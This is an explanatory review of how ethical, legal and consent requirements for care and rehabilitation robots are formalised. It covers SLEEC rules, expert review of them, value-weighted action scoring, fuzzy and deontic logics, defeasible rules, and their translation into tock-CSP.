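| Definition | Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised |
| Formal definition | ∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s) |

Under the formal definition, the system must not monitor a sensor if the patient's consent status is "full" and the sensor is not on her authorised list. This is narrower than the definition in ordinary English. If her status is "partial", the formula imposes no restriction, even though a patient who has given only partial consent has more reason to want one. The two definitions are next to each other on the form, so a reviewer can spot the mismatch.

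Software then generates a rule from the form. The template for an "achieve" goal combines the context event, the condition and the event. Here the rule is roughly "when the system meets the user, and she has been informed and consents to full tracking, then it has obtained consent to full tracking". The template does not use the formal definition, so the limit on sensors has to come from elsewhere in the model, such as the task that applies a partial-tracking protocol.

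An auditor can use this form to trace a rule about consent back to the proxy, the principle and the regulations. The form has no field for who chose the proxy, so the auditor could not tell whether a patient had any say in that choice.

### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and exercise programme. Its nine rules for the robot, written using the process of Townsend and colleagues, cover training sessions, meals and requests for data. The paper labels each clause with the principle it serves, because a single rule may serve different principles in different clauses.

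The researchers marked each clause with the principles it supports (+) or sets back (−). The principles are privacy, dignity, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, and explainability and transparency. For example, under one clause, the session goes ahead with the door open if the training room is too warm and the patient agrees. This clause has a minus for privacy and a plus for beneficence, autonomy and non-maleficence. The marks don't show how much a clause supports or sets back a principle.

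One rule covers a patient who is not exercising during training time:

| Clause | Situation | Robot's response | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute | + beneficence |
| First exception | She did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage her | + beneficence |
| Second exception | The robot has already encouraged her | Ask her on the screen how she is and what she would prefer | + autonomy, + dignity, − beneficence |
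| Third exception | The exercises have caused a physical problem | Tell her the session is suspended and alert a nurse | + non-maleficence, + dignity, + explainability, − beneficence |

At first the robot encourages the patient to exercise, because exercise is good for her. If encouragement fails, her own wishes take priority, and she can ask for a longer rest or a drink of water. If she is hurt, avoiding further harm matters most, and the robot stops the session without asking her.

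The labels do not show how the order of the clauses affects the patient. Each exception applies only if the conditions for all the earlier ones also hold. A patient who hurts herself and stops early, before the robot has encouraged her, will therefore get encouragement instead of a nurse. The researchers chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session whenever a patient temporarily lost motivation. They acknowledge that the robot's main program, rather than these rules, must handle severe physical problems. An auditor who looked only at the plus sign for non-maleficence could easily miss this dependence.

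### The expert review

To check the rules and labels, two of the researchers interviewed four academic experts one at a time. They asked three questions about each rule:

1. Is it correct and effective in preventing or reducing unethical behaviour?
2. Does each clause have the right principles, and are any missing?
3. Does the rule have the right SLEEC labels?

After going through all the rules with each expert, the authors asked whether any were missing. They revised the rules between interviews and adopted a change only when they all agreed on it.

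The experts generally found the rules correct and effective, and suggested small changes to the wording. They also added missing principles and corrected some SLEEC labels. One expert proposed a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness, unless they have said they prefer to exercise in silence. Another suggested two more rules for the warm training room, one for patients who agree to leave the door open and one for patients who don't. The last expert asked for only minor adjustments.

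The main dispute was about requests for a patient's data. The robot shares the data only if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why. The researchers had linked this refusal to autonomy because it depends on the patient's consent. One expert objected that refusing only meets a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserves autonomy. The researchers sided with the first expert, and in the final version the refusal supports the patient's privacy and gives the person asking an explanation. They specified whom each principle concerns because the remaining expert had pointed out that the rule affects two people.

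Both sides may have been partly right, because the exception covers two situations. Refusing respects the patient's choice if she has not consented, but goes against it if she has consented and the person is unauthorised. In the second case, only the law or her privacy can justify refusing. Splitting the exception would have let the researchers label each part separately.

A clause's label doesn't affect when the robot refuses, but it could matter when someone revises the rules. If the law stopped requiring consent, a designer might delete a clause that served only a legal duty, but would have to keep one that protected the patient's autonomy.

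Another of the nine rules raises a similar question. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she cannot eat yet. If her glucose is low, however, it gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. The researchers say this exception supports autonomy. But the robot gives her the food she asked for only because her glucose is low, so it is doubtful that it is deferring to her choice.

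The review is useful evidence that the rules are clear to specialists, but weaker evidence that they reflect the values of people in a rehabilitation centre. The researchers recruited four experts who were easy to reach (convenience sampling), all of whom worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. No patient or nurse took part, and no lawyer helped decide whether the disputed clause was a legal duty. The researchers caution that the rules may miss some ethically relevant situations.

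### Consent without understanding

A robot can satisfy a proxy without serving the value behind it. The ALMI user might say "yes" to an emergency support call because she wants the robot to stop asking, or because she thinks it will phone her daughter. The robot would record her "yes" and follow its rule, but she would not have made a real choice. The risk is considerable for ALMI because its intended users have mild cognitive impairments, and Haklidir notes that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care.

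More information may not solve the problem. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that robots with faces, voices and lifelike movements trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist, even when they know how the robot works. It cites an experiment in which participants did menial tasks and could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. The experiment tested obedience rather than consent to care, but it suggests that people may agree to a robot's request partly because the robot pressures them.

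One response, as with the rule about disclosure, is for an auditor to report only that the robot obtained assent, without concluding from this that it respected the user's autonomy. This makes the finding accurate but leaves the user no better off.

Designers can also use valid consent as a more demanding proxy. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria for it. The person must communicate consent without coercion, while mentally fit and paying attention. They must intend what they agree to, have relevant beliefs that are true and complete, and meet legal conditions such as a minimum age. The party seeking consent must not have the person in its power or mislead them.

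A recorded "yes" shows only that the patient communicated something. A robot could check some of the other criteria, such as her age, but a clinician would probably have to assess her mental fitness in advance. The form used by Silva Junior and colleagues also requires that the patient has been told the purpose and protocol, but it doesn't require anyone to check that she understood them.

Haklidir proposes recording the limits of consent and asking again when it becomes unreliable. The record states who consented, to which actions, in which places, for how long and with what exclusions. It also states whether the robot may pass the consent on to another robot, which by default it may not. The system then calculates a risk score from four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

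Γ = α × irreversibility + β × age of the consent + γ × length of the chain of robots + λ × ambiguity

The weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give her oral medication. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, and the other three quantities have 0.2 each. Giving the medication rates 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for the age of the consent, 0.6 for the length of the chain and 0.3 for ambiguity. The weighted total is 0.495, which exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks for her consent again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot does it without asking. For an irreversible action, such as throwing away a resident's belongings, the system must ask whatever the score. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and Haklidir says that setting them for real use requires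 empirical work.

Asking again helps when consent is old or vague, but a user who misunderstood the question may misunderstand it again. Asking often may also make the problem worse, since Berzuk and colleagues report that some people already regard consent as a formality. Calinescu and colleagues describe consent as an ongoing process that needs renewing only over days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. Designers therefore have to decide how long an answer stays valid, and a period that suits consent to a camera would be far too long for consent to an emergency call.

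A different approach relies less on consent. Berzuk and colleagues draw a comparison with businesses that serve alcohol, which have a legal duty to take steps to keep their customers safe even though the customers chose to drink. By analogy, a robot's makers would have duties that the user's agreement does not remove. The rule about collecting only the minimum personal information could work this way if it applied whether or not the user had accepted the camera. It would protect a user who agreed without understanding, but it would also restrict one who understood and wanted the robot to keep more, perhaps so that her doctor could study how she fell.

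## How actions and rules are scored against values

Designers can replace plus and minus signs, like those on the rehabilitation robot's rules, with numbers. This lets a robot choose between actions that its rules leave open, and lets software compare whole sets of rules. But someone has to pick the numbers, and a small change in them can change what the robot does.

### Norms as limits, values as goals

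Sileno and Zurek propose that norms limit which actions a robot may take, while values guide its choice among those that remain. In their formal sketch, S is the set of situations the robot can be in, and A is the set of actions. A norm is a function that takes a situation and an action and returns one of three labels:

n: S × A → {forbidden, permitted, obligatory}

The function is partial, so a norm can leave some pairs without a label. For example, a rule about emergency calls doesn't label pairs that involve curtains.

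Together, the norms produce a forbidden region F, a permitted region P and an obligatory region O. The acceptable region, AR, is everything outside F under the permissive default, and P and O combined (P ∪ O) under the restrictive default.

A value is a function v that gives each situation and action a number. In situation s, the robot takes the acceptable action with the highest number:

a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) being in AR

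If there are several values, the designers must also choose how to combine the numbers into one. They usually use a weighted sum, but Sileno and Zurek allow other methods.

These definitions of AR treat an obligatory action as merely acceptable. Under the permissive default, a robot that had to call for help could tidy the kitchen instead, as long as no norm forbade tidying. The traditional scheme would prevent this, because it makes omitting an obligatory act impermissible. Sileno and Zurek offer the definitions as examples and leave the details to whichever deontic logic the designers choose.

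When no action is acceptable in a situation, Sileno and Zurek call this an unresolved normative conflict. Under the restrictive default, there can also be no acceptable action because nobody wrote a rule for the situation, which is a gap rather than a conflict. The robot cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, since that is also a decision. Sileno and Zurek propose a second function that takes the norms, the values and the situation as input and returns extra rules about which norm takes priority. The designers can then rewrite the original rules to include these priorities.

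### A missed dose

Suppose a care robot reminds its user to take a tablet. She says she will, but doesn't. The robot can remind her again, alert her nurse, or phone her daughter, who lives next door. One rule expressly permits reminders. Another forbids the robot to discuss her health with her family without her permission, which she has not given. No rule mentions alerting the nurse. The designers score each action from 0 to 10 for each value (the numbers are invented) and try two sets of weights for wellbeing, privacy and autonomy, in that order:

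| Action | Wellbeing | Privacy | Autonomy | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her again | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 | **6.4** |
| Alert the nurse | 8 | 5 | 3 | **6.4** | 5.6 |
| Phone her daughter (forbidden) | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

With the first set of weights, phoning the daughter has the highest total, but the confidentiality rule excludes it, so the robot alerts the nurse. With the second set, the robot reminds the user again. If privacy and autonomy have equal weights, the robot alerts the nurse when the weight on wellbeing is above 0.5 and reminds the user again when it is below 0.5, so a designer's choice between 0.49 and 0.51 determines whether the nurse is told about missed doses.

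This all assumes the permissive default. Under the restrictive default, the robot could not alert the nurse, because no rule expressly permits it, and it would remind the user again regardless of the weights.

Suppose the care company's contract also obliges the robot to phone the daughter first whenever the user misses a dose. This obligation excludes the other two actions, and the confidentiality rule still excludes the call. The acceptable region is empty, so the robot cannot choose an action until someone decides which rule takes priority.

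An auditor who knows the scores but not the weights can partly infer the weights from the robot's actions. *Ethics2vec* (2025) assumes that an agent's strategy is the best one for some weighted sum of criteria, and uses this to derive limits on the weights. In the example, a robot that alerts the nurse must give wellbeing a weight of at least 0.5 if the other two weights are equal. The inference would be wrong if the robot had followed a fixed rule or misheard the user.

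### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, had already simulated a similar choice. Their robot reminds a resident to take medicine, and the resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to an off-site care worker, record it and wait for the next dose, or remind the resident again.

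The robot calculates two scores from −1 to 1 for each action. For autonomy, obeying the resident's instruction scores 1, and only recording the missed dose scores 0.5. Each follow-up reminder scores −0.1 times the number given so far, so the third scores −0.3. Reporting to the care worker scores −0.7, the same as disobeying an instruction.

The wellbeing score comes from a probability distribution that depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has missed. The robot uses the most likely value. Under the published formulas, recording a first missed dose scores about −0.5 for a painkiller and close to −1 for insulin, while reporting it scores about +0.5 and close to +1.

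The robot also has two rules: obey the resident, and report any dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. Unlike Sileno and Zurek's hard limits, either rule can be broken if similar cases, judged in advance by an experienced elder-care practitioner, support breaking it and the action fits the robot's "character". That character consists of three settings: its preference for autonomy, its preference for wellbeing and its willingness to take risks.

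The robot keeps the two scores separate, and its character sets a limit for each. If the robot breaks a rule to serve one value, the score for the other must not fall below (C − 10)/10, where C is the robot's preference for that other value. The minimum is −0.2 for a preference of 8 and −0.7 for a preference of 3.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six cases, which combined three levels of medical importance with either no earlier missed doses or two. In the three most serious cases, all four robots alerted the care worker at the same point. Their characters made a difference in the milder cases. After a first missed dose of a painkiller, for example, a robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk eventually recorded the miss, and one that favoured wellbeing alerted the care worker. A cautious robot that favoured autonomy just kept reminding the resident.

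Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and all but one of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account. One ethicist said the two robots with a strong preference for autonomy should have followed it more closely in one case, even against the expert's opinion. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, and a robot with a badly chosen character could still score well.

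The settings also apply to every medicine at once. A resident in severe pain might want the robot to report a missed painkiller promptly but only record a missed blood-pressure tablet. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no combination of settings would do this.

### Conditions that hold to a degree

Numbers can also help a robot decide whether a rule's conditions apply. The curtain rule depends on whether the user is undressed and whether she is "highly distressed", and these questions don't always have a clear yes or no answer. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. They first replace the "unless" clauses, which they consider ambiguous, with a chain of if–then–else conditions.

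The user rates each kind of clothing herself, so she decides whether a dressing gown alone counts as being dressed. In the paper's example, a top is rated 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, nightwear 0.8 and socks 0.1. The robot adds up the ratings for what she is wearing, counting each kind once, and considers her dressed if the total is at least 0.8. A top and trousers total 0.9, so they are enough. A dressing gown is also enough, because it counts as nightwear.

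For distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature:

1. It works out how far each reading belongs to overlapping categories such as "medium" and "high". For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 165 lies between the two, at about 0.56 medium and 0.44 high.
2. It applies a table of rules, such as "if the user is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Each rule's weight is the lowest of its four degrees of membership, so one poor match is enough to weaken it.
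3. It takes a weighted average of the rules' results, counting low distress as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8.

In the worked example, the average is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the cut-off for "highly distressed" at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

They chose 0.6 because, above that point in their diagram, the "high" region covers more area than the "medium" one. Their formula suggests a cut-off of 0.65 instead. If only medium and high rules apply, 0.65 is the average when both have equal weight, so a score of 0.635 means that the medium rules had slightly more weight. With that cut-off, the robot would have left the curtains closed. The paper does not compare its scores with how distressed people say they are, and a user's heart rate might be raised only because they have just climbed the stairs.

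### Scoring the norms themselves

The same approach can help designers choose between rules. Serramià and colleagues start with a list of candidate norms and a function that maps each norm to the values it supports. An algorithm then looks for the consistent set of norms with the best score. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) defines an early version of this score. A norm supports a value if its goal promotes that value, and the score for a set of norms is the sum of the utilities of all the values that its norms support. Every norm adds at least 1, so adding a norm always raises the score. Designers therefore cannot use the score alone to decide when to stop adding rules.

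It also credits norms for what they are meant to do. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, judge them by their results instead. The designer writes a function f that scores any state of the world from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The alignment of a set of norms N with a value v is the expected score of the final state:

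Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)]

To estimate it, software simulates the world under the norms many times and averages the final scores.

Montes and Sierra use the example of a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. Four norms set the tax rates, the way the money is shared out, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. Montes and Sierra measure equality by how evenly wealth is spread. They treat an outcome as fair when evaders end up poor, and calculate fairness as twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A search program then looked for the best settings for the four norms, testing each candidate in 500 simulated runs.

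| Norms chosen to promote | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting position) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| A combined score for both | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Whichever value scores lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that were best for equality scored badly on fairness, at −0.28. This means that only about 36% of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth, and most evaders became the richest people in the society.

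Punishment had less effect than one might expect. The norms in the last row had the highest fine, 85%, and caught evaders 45% of the time. The norms chosen by the combined score had a lower fine and caught evaders only 31% of the time, yet they were fairer. Montes and Sierra conclude that the norms made evaders poor partly through general taxes and redistribution, which also hurt honest agents. Designers would have missed this if they had assumed that each norm served its intended value.

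A designer could test reminder rules for a care robot in the same way, but would need a realistic simulation of how the user responds to them. The designer would also have to choose which states to score. If only the final state counts, a rule that makes the robot nag all day scores well as long as the user has taken her tablets by bedtime. Montes and Sierra mention two alternatives, averaging the score over every state along the way or taking the lowest score. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) assesses a norm by whether the changes it brings about lead to more preferred states, and compares pairs of norms on this basis.

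### The objection that values share no common scale

A weighted sum assumes that enough privacy can make up for any loss of wellbeing. Many philosophers doubt that values always trade off like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, revised 2025) describes two options as incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

The main argument for incommensurability is that when neither of two options seems better, slightly improving one may not settle the choice. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better. But the person may still think neither is better, which suggests that the careers were never equal.

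A weighted sum cannot represent a choice that stays hard when one option improves slightly. In the missed-dose example, reminding the user and alerting the nurse both score 6 when wellbeing has a weight of 0.5 and the other values 0.25 each. If the designers raised the privacy score for alerting the nurse from 5 to 5.1, perhaps because the message no longer names the medicine, the robot would alert the nurse every time, even though a thoughtful carer might find the choice as hard as before.

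Some philosophers reply that one option is better and we just don't know which. Others think that "better" is a vague term, like "bald", with borderline cases. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". None of these views determines which weights a designer should use. Wang (2025) adds in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the problem would remain even if all the experts agreed about values, because they might also agree that no single set of weights is correct.

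### Orderings, minimums and separate reports

One response is to rank options without putting all the values on one scale. An action can be ruled out if another is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. For instance, reminding the user quietly is better than announcing the missed dose in front of visitors, because it protects her privacy more and is no worse for any other value. Serramià and colleagues also developed a method based on rankings in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020).

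This kind of partial ordering often leaves several options. It eliminates none of the three actions in the missed-dose table, because each scores higher than each of the others on at least one value. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the system must then apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

Wang suggests giving a system several reasonable sets of weights and letting it act only when the same option scores highest under all of them. If the reasonable weights for wellbeing ran from 0.55 to 0.7, alerting the nurse would score higher than another reminder under every set. If they ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the result would depend on the set, and the robot would flag the choice as hard. Making the message to the nurse slightly more private would not change that, consistent with the argument from small improvements. Someone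 still has to decide which weights are reasonable and what the robot does after flagging a choice. Wang doesn't think a person should always take over, because some decisions have to be made too quickly or too often for that.

Setting a minimum score for each value avoids trading one value against another. Sileno and Zurek use these minimums to describe how far a person endorses an obligation. They call it strongly acceptable if the required action meets the person's minimum for every value, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. If the user's minimum were 4 for each value, an obligation to remind her again would be strongly acceptable. An obligation to alert the nurse would be only weakly acceptable, because it scores 3 for autonomy. Minimums don't determine which action to choose if several actions meet them all or none does.

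Montes and Sierra's last set of norms also relies on minimums, since it maximizes the lower of the two scores. But this method still involves comparing the values with each other. A certain spread of wealth counts as being as good as having 87% of evaders in the poorest fifth, because both score 0.74. That equivalence comes from how the designers chose to scale each measure between −1 and 1.

Designers can also report each value separately. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) searches for good norms while treating every value as its own objective, whether or not the values are compatible. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US data to simulate hundreds of policies for allocating livers for transplant. They recorded deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and the severity of patients' illness as separate measures.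 They then identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left the final choice to policymakers.

Policymakers can compare such policies over months, but a care robot has to act within minutes of a missed dose. The people responsible for the robot would therefore have to study the separate scores in advance and choose a rule or a set of weights. If they keep the scores with their decision, an auditor can see how much privacy or autonomy they were willing to give up for the user's wellbeing.

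## Formal languages for rules with exceptions and deadlines

A rule in ordinary English can be clear enough for a nurse to follow but too vague for a programmer to implement. Under the curtain rule, a robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. The wording leaves unclear how the second "unless" relates to the first and how quickly the robot has to act. A formal language gives each rule an exact meaning, so a programmer and an auditor derive the same requirements from it. Philosophers developed the first such languages to study obligation in general, and engineers later designed others for robots.

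### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds an operator, □, to ordinary logic, where □P means that P is obligatory. It defines ◇P, which means that P is permitted, as ¬□¬P ("it is not obligatory that P be false").

Logicians explain these operators using possible worlds. Some worlds are ideal relative to the actual one, because everyone in them meets every obligation. □P is true if P holds in all the ideal worlds, and ◇P is true if P holds in at least one. The axiom □P → ◇P guarantees that at least one ideal world exists. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) explains that obligations therefore cannot conflict. □P and □¬P are never true together, because no world could satisfy both P and ¬P.

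Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, apply this logic to two hospital robots. Robot 1 can end a patient's life support, and robot 2 can delay the delivery of pain medication. There are four possible ethical codes:

- J: robot 1 ought to end life support.
- J*: code J applies, and robot 2 ought to delay the medication.
- O: robot 2 ought not to delay the medication.
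- O*: code O applies, and robot 1 ought not to end life support.

The best outcome occurs if neither robot acts, and the worst if both do. To test whether code O* guarantees the best outcome, Furbach and colleagues used a theorem prover to check whether O* could apply while some ideal world lacked that outcome. The prover showed in about 2.6 seconds that this was contradictory, because O* excludes both actions from every ideal world. Code O doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because it doesn't mention life support and so allows robot 1 to end it in an ideal world.

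The proof covers only worlds in which the robots meet their obligations, so it doesn't show what ought to happen after a robot breaks one.

### Duties that follow a violation

Suppose a care robot ought not to disclose the user's health details to a neighbour. If it does disclose them, it ought to tell the user that it has. If it doesn't, it ought not to tell the user that it has. Suppose also that the robot does disclose them.

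These statements seem consistent, but they are surprisingly hard to express in standard deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. The duty to tell the user is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies because someone has broken another. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compare three ways of formalising an example about theft and punishment that has the same structure. With d for "the robot discloses the details" and t for "the robot tells the user that it has", the three versions are:

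| Statement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ought not to disclose | □¬d | □¬d | □¬d |
| It discloses | d | d | d |
| If it discloses, it ought to tell her | d → □t | □(d → t) | d → □t |
| If it does not disclose, it ought not to tell her | □(¬d → ¬t) | □(¬d → ¬t) | ¬d → □¬t |
| Result | Contradiction | Third statement is redundant | Fourth statement is redundant |

In version 1, the second and third statements imply □t. The first and fourth imply □¬t, because the robot discloses nothing in any ideal world and so should not tell her that it has. These conclusions contradict each other.

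Version 2 is consistent, but its third statement adds nothing. No ideal world contains a disclosure, so "if it discloses, then t" is true in all of them, whatever t stands for. The first and fourth statements still imply □¬t, so under this version a robot that has disclosed her details ought to keep quiet about it.

Furbach and colleagues prefer version 3, which is consistent and gives the robot a duty to tell the user. Its fourth statement is true only because its "if" part is false, since the robot did disclose. The ideal worlds are also odd, because in them the robot has disclosed nothing, yet tells her that it has.

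Dyadic deontic logics avoid these problems by making obligation conditional. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that O(t | d) means t is obligatory given d. The logician Lennart Åqvist's systems rank worlds from better to worse, and O(t | d) is true, roughly, if t holds in the best worlds where d holds. The best worlds overall contain no disclosure and no report of one. Among the worlds with a disclosure, those where the robot tells the user are better than those where it doesn't. All three duties are then true without contradiction, because each concerns the best worlds in a different group. The same source notes that the General Data Protection Regulation also contains a contrary-to-duty structure, so the problem arises in actual law as well as in philosophers' examples.

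*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) presents a logic that derives a duty only if it is consistent with the known facts. In its example, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it for approval. Once the facts include that she hasn't reviewed it, the logic derives only the duty not to submit it. This tells her what to do next, but an auditor would also want to see the duty she broke.

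*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses a form of logic programming and treats norms as constraints that can be pre-empted. It argues that the solution should be simple, because people cope with such cases easily. It also describes attempts to solve the problem by distinguishing when duties apply. For the care robot, the duty not to disclose applies before the disclosure, and the duty to tell the user applies afterwards. Languages for robots mostly work this way, since they have to represent time anyway.

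### Exceptions and defeasible rules

Exceptions cause a different problem, because they apply when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose one formula obliges the robot to open the curtains when the user asks, and another obliges it to keep them closed when she asks while undressed. In the second case both formulas apply, and standard deontic logic produces a contradiction. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new fact never removes a conclusion, so learning that she is undressed can't cancel the duty to open the curtains.

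Designers can avoid the contradiction by writing the exception into the first formula, so that the formula applies only when she asks and is dressed. But they would then have to edit it every time they thought of another exception.

Defeasible logics let a new fact cancel a conclusion. A theory in the system of *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) has three parts: facts, rules, and a superiority relation that states which rule wins when two conflict. The curtain rule could become three defeasible rules:

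- r1: if she asks, open the curtains.
- r2: if she asks and is undressed, do not open them.
- r3: if she asks and is highly distressed, open them.

The designers also state that r2 overrides r1 and r3 overrides r2. If she asks while undressed but calm, r1 and r2 conflict, and r2 applies. If she is undressed and highly distressed, r3 overrides r2, so the robot opens the curtains.

Some logics derive the priorities automatically. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), more specific obligations override more general ones. This would place r2 above r1, because r2 has r1's condition plus another. It would not settle the conflict between r2 and r3, since being undressed is no more specific than being distressed. A related approach assigns each obligation a strength and lets stronger obligations override weaker ones. For the curtain rule, people would still have to decide that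 distress matters more than modesty, then set the superiority relation or the strengths to match.

Defeasible logic can also represent both of von Wright's kinds of permission, weak and strong.

### The SLEEC language

Few nurses or lawyers could check a page of these formulas. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines a language that is closer to English and still supports defeasible reasoning. A journal version appeared in 2025.

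A specification in this language has two blocks. The first declares the events and measures that the rules use. Event names start with a capital letter, as in MealTime, and measure names start with a lowercase letter, as in userOccupied. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a step on an ordered scale, such as light, moderate or strong for wind. The block can also declare constants and leave their values open until someone installs the robot, for instance, to suit a user's preferences.

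The second block contains the rules, which use these keywords:

- **when** introduces the trigger, which is always an event, sometimes with a condition on measures.
- **then** introduces the response, which is an event that must happen or, with "not", one that must not.
- **within** sets a time. For a required event it is a deadline, and for a forbidden event it is how long the prohibition lasts.
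- **unless** introduces a defeater. It can replace the response with another one or, if it gives no response, cancel it.
- **otherwise** gives a fallback for when the robot misses a deadline.

The word "defeater" has a narrower meaning in defeasible logic, where a defeater only blocks a conclusion and cannot put another in its place.

A rule for the dressing robot uses "otherwise" to set a fallback. If the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to get her agreement to try again. Otherwise it must call support, unless she does not assent. A fallback can have its own deadline, which starts when the first one expires. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must examine a patient within 30 minutes of meeting them, or otherwise visit them within 5 minutes. The visit can therefore be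 as late as 35 minutes after the meeting.

The grammar has no word for "may", so a rule can permit an action only by not restricting it, or by cancelling its own restriction with an "unless" clause. Getir Yaman and colleagues require every prohibition to have a trigger and a time limit, so that a rule cannot disable an action permanently. A designer therefore cannot directly write a rule that the robot must never sell pictures of the user.

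*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses a variant that adds scopes, which limit a rule to a setting or period such as training time, and "after", which delays a response. In the rehabilitation centre, "after" gives a patient a minute's rest before the robot shows the next exercise. A deadline alone could not guarantee that rest, because a robot can meet a deadline by acting at once.

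### Three rules for the care robot

Calinescu and colleagues wrote three rules for the ALMI robot in the SLEEC language, covering mealtimes, smoke alarms and falls.

| Rule | SLEEC language | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes | When it is time for the user's meal, tell her within ten minutes. |
| R1, exception | unless userOccupied then RemindLater | If she is busy with something the robot should not interrupt, remind her later instead. |
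| R2 | when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes. |
| R3 | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | When the robot finds someone on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes. |
| R3, exception | unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If she does not assent to the call, do not make it during those four minutes. |

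R2 has no exception, so the robot must call about smoke even if the user objects. R3 is the first version of the rule about falls. Its designers later limited the exception to responsive users. They also cut the prohibition to one minute, because the longer prohibition could conflict with R2.

### Translation into a timed process algebra

Getir Yaman and colleagues give such rules a precise meaning by translating them into tock-CSP, a timed version of the process algebra CSP (communicating sequential processes). A process algebra describes which sequences of events a system can go through. In tock-CSP, an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time.

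Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, monitors the response, and starts again. If one tock is a minute, R2 becomes:

R2 = Trigger ; Monitoring ; R2

Trigger = (SmokeDetectorAlarm → Skip) [] (CallEmergencySupport → Trigger)

Monitoring = 2 ◀ (CallEmergencySupport → Skip)

The semicolon means "followed by", the arrow means "and then", the square brackets mark a choice, and Skip means the process has finished. While the process waits for an alarm, the robot may call emergency support any number of times, because R2 does not restrict calls made for other reasons. Once the alarm goes off, "2 ◀" allows at most two tocks before the call. The trace "alarm, tock, call" therefore complies with the rule, but "alarm, tock, tock, tock, call" breaks it by one tock.

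The time unit affects how strict the deadline is. With one-minute tocks, if the alarm goes off just after one tock, the robot can let two more pass and call just before the next, almost three minutes after the alarm. With one-second tocks, the error is less than a second. The software that Getir Yaman and colleagues built converts all times to seconds.

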